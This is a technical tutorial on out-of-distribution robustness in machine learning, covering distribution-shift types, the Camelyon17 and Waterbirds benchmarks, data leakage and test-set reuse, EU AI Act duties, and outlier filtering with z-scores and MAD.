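# Development-time measures for out-of-distribution robustness: data separation, cleaning, normalisation, augmentation and loss re-weighting

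## Why accuracy falls in a new domain, and what developers can change

Out-of-distribution robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. Many models lack it. For example, a classifier that finds tumours reliably in tissue slides from three hospitals may do much worse on slides from a fourth, where the laboratory stains its tissue differently. A model that identifies animals in photographs from one set of automatic cameras may fail at a new site with different light and vegetation. A *domain* is a source of data with its own statistical character, such as a hospital, camera, country or year. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

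Shifts have ordinary causes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who collects handwritten characters and discards the illegible ones, which leaves the dataset neater than real handwriting. It also mentions models that forecast electricity demand from past usage and weather, and that fail once the climate changes or households adopt renewable energy. Developers can seldom change the new domain, but they control the training data, the form in which inputs reach the model, the loss that training minimises, and the choice among finished models.

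### Plain training and the three sets of data

Supervised training starts from $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ (an image, say) and a label $y_i$ (tumour or no tumour). The model $f_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each error, for instance minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The training loss is the average of these numbers, and plain training looks for the parameters that make it smallest:

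$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Every example counts equally. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

Users care about a different quantity, the expected loss on the data they will feed to the model, $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{use}}}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$. For a fixed model, the training average approaches the expected loss under the *training* distribution as $n$ grows. The two expected losses are equal if the distributions are the same, but if they differ, more data from the same sources only brings the average closer to the expected loss under the wrong distribution.

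Even without a shift, accuracy can be lower on new data than on the training data. A large network can fit every training example, partly by memorising, so a training loss near zero is weak evidence of accuracy on other data. Developers therefore split their data into three sets. They fit $\theta$ on the training set. They use the validation set to compare settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty on large parameters, and to decide when to stop training. They keep the test set for one final estimate. The more candidates they compare on the validation set, the more the best score is due to luck, so the final estimate needs test data that played no part in the choice. Leakage, meaning information from validation or test data that reaches the model or the choices made about it, makes the final estimate too high.

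A random split draws the training, validation and test sets from the same domains. The test score then estimates accuracy in those domains, so it may be of little use to someone installing the model in another hospital.

### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. It can also be written as a mixture of groups, $p(x,y) = \sum_g q_g\, p_g(x,y)$, where $q_g$ is the share of group $g$. Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors changes.

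| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | A camera at a new site takes more of its pictures at night; a deer at night is still a deer |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | Half of the training slides contain tumour, against one in a hundred in screening |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | possibly $p(x)$ | A website tightens its rules, and a comment that moderators used to accept now counts as toxic |
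| Subpopulation shift | the shares $q_g$ | each $p_g(x,y)$ | Most training images come from the Americas, most images in use from Africa |

These categories overlap. For example, label shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, by Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all training patches contain tumour, and 90% of patches with a certain suspicious look do. In a screening programme where only 1% of patches contain tumour, about 8% of patches with that look do. A model that still predicts 90% for them is wrong, even though tumour and healthy tissue look the same as before.

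Concept shift is harder to address because the training labels reflect a relation that no longer holds. Cleaning, augmenting or re-weighting the old examples cannot reveal the new relation, so developers need labels from the new domain or at least a description of what has changed. Authors also define the terms differently. Tamang and colleagues treat "concept shift" and "semantic shift" as the same thing and include entirely new classes, such as foxes for a classifier trained on cats and dogs.

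### New proportions or a new domain

The distinction that matters most for choosing a remedy is between subpopulation shift and *domain generalisation*. It comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark (a standard collection of data and tests) of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. *WILDS* describes the training and test distributions as mixtures of domains, with shares $q_d^{\text{train}}$ and $q_d^{\text{test}}$. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the shares differ. In domain generalisation, the test domains do not occur in training. Researchers mostly judge a model by its accuracy on the worst domain under subpopulation shift, and by its average accuracy in domain generalisation.

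The notation makes it easy to see why re-weighting belongs mainly to subpopulation shift. To make the training loss stand for the test mixture, a developer multiplies the loss of each example from domain $d$ by

$$w_d = \frac{q_d^{\text{test}}}{q_d^{\text{train}}}$$

A region with 2% of the training images and 20% of the images in use gets a weight of 10, the second share divided by the first. For a hospital absent from training, the divisor is zero and there are no examples to weight. Re-weighting can still help a little if the new hospital resembles a blend of the old ones, but the developer would have to know about the resemblance. Consistent with this, Koh and colleagues found that a method that concentrates on the domain with the highest loss beat plain training only on their one dataset with a pure subpopulation shift.

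Real problems often combine new domains with familiar ones that are unevenly represented. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to classify land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. The test years are new, but the regions also appear in training, in unequal numbers. A domain may also be so rare in training that its weight would have to be very large, which in practice is close to the domain being absent.

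### Camelyon17: tumours in slides from five hospitals

The standard example of domain generalisation in medicine is the WILDS version of Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, with ten from each hospital. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and the model has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of each patch contain any tumour.

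They trained a DenseNet-121, a common image network, from scratch ten times, using plain training and a different random seed each time. The accuracies below are averages over those runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Set | Source | Patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | three hospitals, 30 slides | 302,436 | |
| Validation, same hospitals | the same 30 slides | 33,560 | 93.2% (5.2) |
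| Validation, new hospital | fourth hospital, 10 slides | 34,904 | 84.9% (3.1) |
| Test | fifth hospital, 10 slides | 85,054 | 70.3% (6.4) |

Half of the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model is 43 points better than guessing on the familiar hospitals but only 20 points better on the fifth, so it loses more than half of its advantage. The equal class balance also rules out label shift. According to earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite, the hospitals differ mainly in staining, which does not affect whether the tissue contains tumour. The shift in Camelyon17 is therefore close to a covariate shift, although some colours in the new hospital's slides may hardly occur in the training slides.

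The 93.2% comes from patches of the same slides used in training, so it probably overestimates accuracy for new patients at the same hospitals. The 84.9% is also somewhat inflated, because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the fourth hospital was highest. They chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive, so another choice might have given a smaller drop.

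Koh and colleagues tested whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder by moving one of its ten slides, about 6% of its patches, into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results varied a good deal between runs, but the difference is about three times its standard error. Adding one slide would not help so much if the slides were inherently harder, so at least half of the accuracy gap seems to come from the shift itself.

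The drop is also reproducible. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the same network, trained with random image flips for ten passes through the data instead of five, reached 96.6% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% on those from the two unseen hospitals. These figures don't show how much accuracy a typical model loses in a typical new domain, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop. They left out real shifts that did little harm, such as Yelp reviews by new users and Yelp reviews from later years.

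### Waterbirds: a background that predicts the label

Waterbirds is artificial, and it isolates one cause of failure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either forest or open water. The task is to tell waterbirds (puffins, mallards, albatrosses and the like) from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Class and background together define four groups:

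| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Some papers print these counts under the wrong names. Sagawa and colleagues give a total of 4,795 images and identify the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024) lists all four counts, and only the arrangement above fits both Sagawa and colleagues' description and the 95% rule. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reverses both the birds and the backgrounds. Its table lists the 56 as landbirds on water and the 3,498 as waterbirds on water. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats the reversed table, which makes waterbirds appear to be the majority class, although they are fewer than a quarter of the images.

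The link between background and class is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues divided each class evenly between the two backgrounds. The same classifier would score 50% there, and would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

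Plain training has a similar but less extreme effect. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, another common image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% when groups were weighted by their shares of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Errors on rare groups barely change this kind of average. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so errors on 40% of them would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

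A model can fit all 240 exceptions in training and still fail on new ones. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with synthetic data. They gave a linear classifier one feature that reliably indicated the class, a second that correlated with the class at 0.8 but was four times as large, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The reliable feature alone would have separated the classes almost without error. Plain training nevertheless produced a classifier that used the large feature for most cases and the noise to memorise the exceptions. Memorised noise is useless on new examples, so the classifier got the exceptions in the test data wrong.

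Waterbirds is a subpopulation shift, since all four groups occur in training and only their shares change. It is a clean test of whether a method can avoid relying on a known correlation, but weaker evidence of how the method will perform on a new hospital or camera. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic shifts may not carry over to real ones.

### The order of work

Developers can take the measures in the following order. Each rests on an assumption about a domain that they may not yet have seen.

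1. Splitting the data by domain assumes that the held-out hospitals or cameras differ from the training ones in roughly the way the new one will.
2. Cleaning assumes that the examples removed are errors, and not rare cases that are common in the new domain.
3. Normalising, which puts inputs on a common scale of brightness, colour or size, assumes that the differences it removes say nothing about the label.
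4. Augmenting, which adds altered copies of training examples, assumes that the alterations resemble the new domain's peculiarities and leave the label correct.
5. Weighting assumes that the new domain contains the same kinds of example in other proportions, and that developers know those proportions or at least which groups are at risk.
6. Selecting a model assumes that the candidate with the best validation score will also be among the best in the new domain.
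7. Testing assumes that the test domain can stand in for the new one, and that neither the model nor its developers have made use of it before.

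## Keeping training, validation and test data apart

Developers need to set aside test data to tell whether cleaning, normalising, augmenting or re-weighting has helped. Splitting the data does not itself make a model more robust, and it slightly reduces accuracy because the test examples cannot be used for training.

A faulty measurement distorts those later decisions. Suppose a new colour augmentation raises a tumour classifier's accuracy in unfamiliar hospitals from 70% to 78%. If most test patches have near-copies in the training set, the test score may be 97% with or without the augmentation, and the developers will probably drop it. They may also pick the wrong model, since near-copies raise the test score of a model that memorises its training data more than that of one that has learned what tumours look like.

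Such faults are common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers reporting leakage across 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected studies. By mid-2024 their online list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

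### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Developers score the model on its own training data | A model that has memorised every case scores 100% |
| Preprocessing on all data | Test cases influence how the pipeline transforms the training data | Copying cases of a rare class before the split, so that copies land on both sides |
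| Feature selection on all data | Test labels influence which features the model receives | Picking the genes that best separate the classes in the whole dataset |
| Duplicates | The same case occurs in training and test data | One recording stored twice under different names |
| Illegitimate features | A feature gives away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
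| Temporal leakage | The model learns from data later than the test data | Training on 2020 and testing on 2018 |
| Dependence | Test cases are related to training cases | Tissue images of one patient on both sides |
| Sampling bias | The test cases do not represent the population of interest | Testing an autism classifier without the borderline cases |

This taxonomy has no separate row for choosing among finished models by their test scores, but the practice fits under the broader heading "lack of clean separation", which covers modelling and evaluation as well as preprocessing.

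Leakage usually means that information passes from the test set to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan also count sampling bias as leakage, although it need not involve this, because it too produces a score that is too high for the population the claim is about. One of their examples is a pneumonia model trained on images from one hospital that did badly on images from another. By this standard, the 93.2% accuracy that Koh and colleagues measured on Camelyon17 slides from the hospitals used for training is acceptable for those hospitals, but becomes leakage if presented as the accuracy in hospitals generally. Developers therefore need to decide what the score should estimate before they split the data.

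### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

Most pipelines transform their inputs before training, for example by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A developer who computes the mean over the whole dataset lets the test cases influence that mean. Textbooks warn against this, but the damage depends heavily on whether the preprocessing uses the labels.

Roth measured how workflow errors change a model's score on 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes to predict and a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features. Each dataset went through a correct workflow and a copy with one deliberate error, with the same random seed and the same five-fold cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and trains the model five times, each time scoring it on the part left out of training. Comparing each dataset only with itself cancels out differences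 in difficulty between datasets. Roth reports the change in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Computing the scaling constants on all the data changed AUC by 0.000 on average for both logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees. Other steps that ignore the labels, such as removing outliers or grouping numbers into bins, changed it by 0.001 or less. A chain of scaling, encoding and dimension reduction lowered AUC by 0.007, which is slightly outside the bound of 0.005 in Roth's abstract. Even in samples of 50 rows, leaky scaling added 0.005. Leaky scaling has little effect because the mean of 1,901 rows is nearly the same as the mean of the 1,521 rows in a training fold, and contains no information about the labels.

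Steps that use the labels are riskier. Target encoding replaces each category, such as a postcode, with the share of positive cases in it. When Roth included the test rows in computing those shares, AUC rose by 0.021. Selecting features on all the data changed AUC by only 0.001 on 72 datasets with fewer features than rows, but raised it by 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows.

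The inflation can be far larger in small studies. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, examined classifiers that infer emotions from EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp. In their data, 32 people each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated their feelings, and the classifiers had to separate high from low ratings of pleasantness. Accuracy was 62.2% when they selected features on the training trials alone, and 77.4% when they selected them on all trials, including the test trials. They then fitted an EEG cap to a watermelon, cut the recording into 40 one-minute trials and labelled these at random, so that there was nothing to predict. Selecting features on all trials still raised accuracy by 17 percentage points.

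Fitting every preprocessing step on the training fold alone prevents leakage and takes almost no effort, since common software does it automatically. Roth's near-zero result for scaling comes from random splits, where training and test rows have the same mean apart from chance, so it doesn't show that leakage is harmless when testing on a new hospital. If that hospital's slides are darker, including them in the calculation shifts the scaling constants and leaks information about the new domain into the pipeline.

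### Copies and relatives on both sides

EEG researchers often cut each trial into short segments to get more examples. Segments from the same trial share a label, and they also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to emotion. Khan and colleagues compared a random split of the segments with a split that kept each trial together. Their classifier labelled each segment by majority vote among its five nearest neighbours in the training set.

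Accuracy was about 53% when each example was a whole trial. It passed 90% when each trial was cut into six segments and the segments were split at random, and it came close to 100% with 60 segments per trial. When all segments of a trial stayed on the same side of the split, accuracy remained around 52% at every segment length. Accuracy on the watermelon data rose similarly under random splitting. The classifier could match a test segment to a training segment from the same minute and copy its label. Khan and colleagues judged that 58 of 101 published papers on this dataset had split their segments at random, although they often had to infer the procedure from incomplete descriptions.

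Each classifier was trained and tested on data from the same person, so the 52% still applies only to new videos watched by someone whose data the model already has, not to new people.

The proportions that a paper reports sometimes rule out a split by person. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) discusses a system that recognises rescue gestures from a drone and scored above 99%. Its developers filmed six people and put a random 10% of the frames into the test set. A tenth of six people is less than one person, so everyone in the test set must also have appeared in training. Varga argues only from this arithmetic and the published curves, so how much the overlap inflated the score remains unknown.

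Standard benchmarks have the same defect. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the usual test collection for time series classification, to their origins and found leakage in 41. In 17 of these, at least one test series was identical to a training series. The worst case they name is PowerCons, where 67 of the 180 test series also appeared in the training set. In the other 24, training and test data shared people or recording sessions in a way that did not suit the task. Another 65 datasets lacked the documentation needed to check their sources, so 41 is a minimum.

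The right way to split data depends on the question. The archive contains recordings from an experiment on whether airway pressure reveals bleeding in pigs. Testing this requires pigs that are absent from the training data. However, the archive uses the recordings for a different task, identifying which of 52 pigs produced a trace, which requires the same pigs in the training and test sets but different recordings of them.

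Roth copied test rows into the training data to see which models benefit from duplicates. The table gives the average gain in AUC divided by the standard deviation of the gain across datasets, so a larger number means that the duplicates inflated AUC more consistently.

| Algorithm | 10% duplicates | 30% duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.44 | 0.48 |
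| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Single decision tree | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Models gain more when they can memorise single cases more easily. XGBoost is a strong predictor, but its default settings limit how closely it can fit any one row, so it gains less than an unrestricted decision tree. The average gains in AUC ranged from 0.001 to 0.073. Roth did not test neural networks, but expects those without explicit limits on fitting to gain at least as much as random forests.

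Exact copies are easy to find by comparing files or their hashes, but near-copies take more work. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one car maker whose teams build camera systems for the road and the cabin. All six who worked directly on data and models had come across leakage, mostly after random splits. One had pooled the images from all vehicles and put a random 70% into training. Another found the same stretch of road in both sets, filmed in opposite directions.

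The engineers usually become suspicious when a score is too good, for example in situations with little training data. Some look for related images by converting each image into a vector with a pretrained network and grouping images whose vectors lie close together. Others group images by GPS position, weather or time of day and then assign each whole group to one side of the split. Several want an evaluation set that nobody may change, and one would take it from entirely different places. The interviews cover a single company and contain no measurements, so they can't show how well these checks work.

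### Choosing a model by its test score

Suppose a developer has 20 models and each would be right on 80% of all future cases. The developer scores them on the same 400 test cases. Chance moves each score, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

or two percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the scores behave like 20 separate draws from a roughly normal distribution, and the highest of 20 such draws lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean:

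$$0.80 + 1.87 \times 0.02 \approx 0.837$$

The developer reports about 83.7% for a model whose accuracy is 80%. On fresh data the same model would average 80% again.

Models with the same training data tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the bonus smaller. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the bonus is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.75$ it halves, and the winner's expected score is about 81.9%. A larger test set also reduces the bonus. With 4,000 independent cases and independent errors, the expected winning score is 81.2%.

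Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner's lead usually comes from both luck and merit. Picking the candidate with the highest score is reasonable, as long as the developer does not report that score as the estimate of future accuracy.

Roth found that picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised AUC by 0.040 on average, with a gain in 92% of the datasets. Picking the best of ten random seeds for one algorithm raised it by 0.045. Both effects are many times larger than that of leaky scaling. Part of the 0.040 is real improvement that a developer could also have got by choosing on validation data, because the clean workflow used for comparison picks a configuration at random. Treating the seed experiment as a measure of pure luck, Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from picking configurations at around 2,000 rows and about 10% at 10,000.

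Several of the numbers are hard to reconcile. In a separate experiment, the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 with random forests and nothing with logistic regression, which gives the same result for every seed. If 0.016 is used instead of 0.045, luck explains at most 40% of the gain from choosing configurations. The estimated luck also falls from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, although sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size and should have reduced it only to about 0.037. The group of datasets also changes between those two sizes. When both workflows took just one configuration, the "leaky" one scored 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but over 2,047 datasets the difference is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the two workflows probably differ in something besides the peeking.

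Selection on test scores matters much more than scaling on all the data, at least for tables of ordinary size split at random. This ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Roth calls it an open question whether the findings extend to images and text, and had not released the raw results when the preprint appeared.

Khan and colleagues got similar results with small samples. When they included the test data in tuning the classifier's settings, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 84.4% on the pleasantness task and from 50.5% to 77.6% on the watermelon.

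Error bars from cross-validation can be too narrow. Researchers often take the standard deviation of the scores from five folds, divide it by $\sqrt{5}$ and report a 95% interval. Roth checked such intervals against large held-out samples and found that only 55% contained the held-out value. The formula assumes the five scores are independent, but the five models share most of their training data. Leaving out the division raised the coverage to about 87%.

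### Test sets that a whole field reuses

The same problem occurs on a larger scale with public benchmarks. For about a decade, image researchers scored their models on the same test images and kept the designs that did best. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether the published scores had become too high by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used the same image sources and followed the original instructions to annotators. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

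Roth cites the ImageNet drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues concluded otherwise. They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts, where $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the distributions behind the two sets:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{reuse}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{different images}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

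Sampling error is too small to explain the drop in accuracy, because it is only about one point with 10,000 new ImageNet images. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compares models from different years to separate the effect of test-set reuse from that of a difference in the images. If reuse were the main cause, later models should have lost the most accuracy on the new test set, since they followed more rounds of tuning on the old one, but they lost slightly less than earlier models. AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the ImageNet models, a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.7 points. The order of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

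The size of the old test set also makes luck an unlikely explanation. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so a good model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.17 points. Choosing the best of a thousand equally good models with independent errors would raise the score by only about half a point. Researchers who use earlier scores to design each new model can overfit faster than that, but 11 points would be a lot of overfitting.

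Recht and colleagues instead suspect that the new images are slightly harder. Part of their evidence comes from the annotation step, in which paid workers select the pictures that show a given class. The researchers assembled three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled candidates. The sets differed in how often workers had selected each image.

| Test set | Average share of workers who selected an image | Change in accuracy from the original set |
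|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing only the selection rule thus moved accuracy by 14 points. But differences in the share do not fully explain the results, because accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set than on the original test set, even though the average share was almost the same (0.71 in the original). Either some other property makes the new images harder, or a share based on about ten workers per image is too rough a measure of difficulty.

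The paper also acknowledges that reuse might have lowered every model's score by about the same number of points, which its comparison could not detect. Still, its evidence favours harder images as the explanation, contrary to Roth's reading. The result is sobering for anyone interested in new domains, because a careful attempt to reproduce the *same* domain produced a drop comparable to those from many real shifts.

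Reusing a test set becomes dangerous when the set is small and developers react to every score. Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). As Roth summarises it, a held-out set becomes less valid as developers base more decisions on it, and methods from differential privacy can slow the decline. When developers query the set, these methods add controlled random noise to the answers, so that no answer depends much on any single record. Developers can then query the set repeatedly with a known guarantee of accuracy. Roth prefers the stricter rule of one assessment per held-out set, because software can enforce it. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm protects competitions by restricting what entrants learn from the test set. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may unintentionally follow something like it.

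### Splitting by patient, site and time

Splitting the data by whole units, such as patients, instead of by single examples keeps related examples together. Developers list the units, assign each one to training, validation or test, and only then collect its images. In cross-validation, all images of a patient go into the same fold. Developers should cut slides into patches, copy rare cases and create altered versions of images after the split, so that everything derived from one patient stays in the same set.

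A split by patient estimates accuracy for new patients but, like any random split, only at the training hospitals. Write $a_d$ for the model's accuracy on new patients in domain $d$. If the test patients come from the training hospitals in the same proportions, the expected test accuracy is

$$\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}\, a_d$$

A hospital absent from training has a share of zero, so its accuracy adds nothing to the sum, and the expected score is the same whether that accuracy is 90% or 50%.

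To estimate how well a model will work at new hospitals, developers have to keep entire hospitals out of training. With five hospitals, they can train five times, leave out a different hospital each time and look at all five scores. The number of hospitals then matters more than the number of images. Suppose accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of eight points. A score from one test hospital will typically miss the average by about eight points, whether the hospital supplies a thousand patches or 85,000. Averaging over four randomly chosen hospitals would cut the typical error to about four points. Few developers can set aside four hospitals, and doing so also reduces the variety of the training data. The validation set, which developers use to choose between models, can come from the training hospitals or from a separate one.

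If the model will predict future events, developers have to train it on data up to some date and test it on later data. They can repeat this with successive dates. Every feature must have been available at the time of prediction. In medical imaging, a split by date alone puts a patient in both the training and test sets if they have scans from before and after the cut-off. This overlap is harmless if the system will serve returning patients, but it inflates the test score if all its patients will be new.

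There is little evidence on how much results differ between random and chronological splits. Roth compared the two while holding the size of the training set constant. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, the random split gave an AUC that was 0.023 higher on average, but the difference was positive in only 57% of them. The largest gap was on credit-card fraud data, at 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on the full data. On 92 series of currency prices, where Roth expected no usable pattern over time, the average gap was −0.006. There is even less evidence on splits by group, which comes from a single dataset of advertisement clicks where the difference was about 0.01. Public tabular datasets often lack the patient or customer IDs needed for this comparison.

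### Requirements of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that recommends employees for promotion. Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to work. A provider that sells to hospitals across Europe would struggle to meet that requirement if all its test patients came from one city.

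Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and to be resilient to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The article does not set a minimum figure or prescribe how to split data.

Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), gives more detail in a non-binding guide to robustness, revised on 10 December 2025. The guide describes robustness partly as keeping the measured accuracy on inputs that are within the system's intended domain but absent from the training and validation data. AESIA advises providers to set robustness targets and metrics first, then plan and run experiments, compare the results with the targets, and return to an earlier stage if the system falls short. In its example of a promotion system,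 the provider builds a separate validation set for each property it wants to check and uses none of these sets in training.

In another example, the provider of software that detects false complaints randomly replaces 5% of the words in known complaints and checks whether the classification changes. This covers small changes to known complaints, and AESIA notes that the test's guarantees do not extend to other samples. To find out how the software performs on complaints from another region, the provider would still need complaints from that region.

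A European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in preparation when AESIA revised the guide. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

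## Removing outliers and filtering training data

After setting aside the test data, developers usually clean the training set. Examples can look odd for different reasons, and the reason determines whether deleting them makes a model better or worse in a new domain.

| Kind of example | Case | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording error | A scanner saves a slide as a black rectangle | The model no longer fits a fault of the equipment |
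| Wrong label | Someone files a tumour patch as healthy | The model no longer fits a false relation |
| Rare but correct case | A waterbird stands on land | The model loses the examples most like those that may be common elsewhere |

Removing mislabelled examples can help in any domain, because their labels are wrong wherever the model is used. The same is usually true of recording errors, unless the fault also occurs in deployment. For example, a model trained without blurred slides may perform poorly at a new hospital whose scanner often blurs them. Rare but correct examples are worth keeping, but most outlier detectors score them as highly as errors.

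### Scores for single values

Checks on format, data type and range catch the most obvious recording errors. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of brain scans, whose brightness values must lie within a known range. A limit based on knowledge of the instrument doesn't reject a value just because it is rare.

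Statistical detectors compare each value with the rest of the sample. The z-score is the distance from the mean $\bar x$ in standard deviations $s$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{s}$$

A common rule removes every value with a z-score above 3 or below −3. The values 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 50 have a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 16.2, so 50 has a z-score of 33/16.2, or about 2.0, and the rule keeps it. The z-score is this low because the outlier raises both the mean and the standard deviation. In a sample of $n$ values, no z-score can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, so a cut-off of 3 can't remove anything from a sample of ten or fewer. For six values the limit is 2.04, and the rule would keep the last value even if it were 5,000.

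The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is much less sensitive to extreme values. The median of the six values is 10.5, and their distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 39.5. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 1.0. The robust score of 50 is then

$$0.6745 \times \frac{50 - 10.5}{1.0} \approx 27$$

The factor 0.6745 puts the score on the same scale as a z-score when the data follow a normal distribution. The other five values have absolute scores of about 1 or less, so a cut-off of 3 removes only the 50. The method fails when more than half of the values are identical, because the MAD is then zero.

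Neither score shows whether 50 is a mistake. It is probably a typing error if the data are the ages of patients at a children's clinic, but it may be the most important case in the sample if they are tumour diameters in millimetres.

Whether a filter removes a sample also depends on the group it is compared with. Suppose 95% of slides have a brightness near 100 with a spread of 5, and the other 5% come from a hospital whose slides lie near 140. An ordinary slide from that hospital is about eight spreads from the median of the pooled data, so a filter that uses the pooled median deletes nearly all of the hospital's slides. The filter would keep an ordinary slide if it compared the slide with its own hospital's median.

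### Distance in feature space and training loss

For images and text, developers can use a trained network to turn each example into a vector $\phi(x)$. They average the vectors of each class to get its centre $\mu_c$, measure the distance $\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_c \rVert$ from each example to the centre of its labelled class, and remove the most distant examples. Mislabelled examples tend to lie far from that centre, but so do unusual members of the class.

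Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, compared this distance-based filter with one based on training loss. They mislabelled 40% of a small set of handwritten digits, giving every mislabelled example of a class the same wrong label. Filtering by distance raised accuracy from 66.7% to 70.3%, and filtering by loss raised it to 85.0%.

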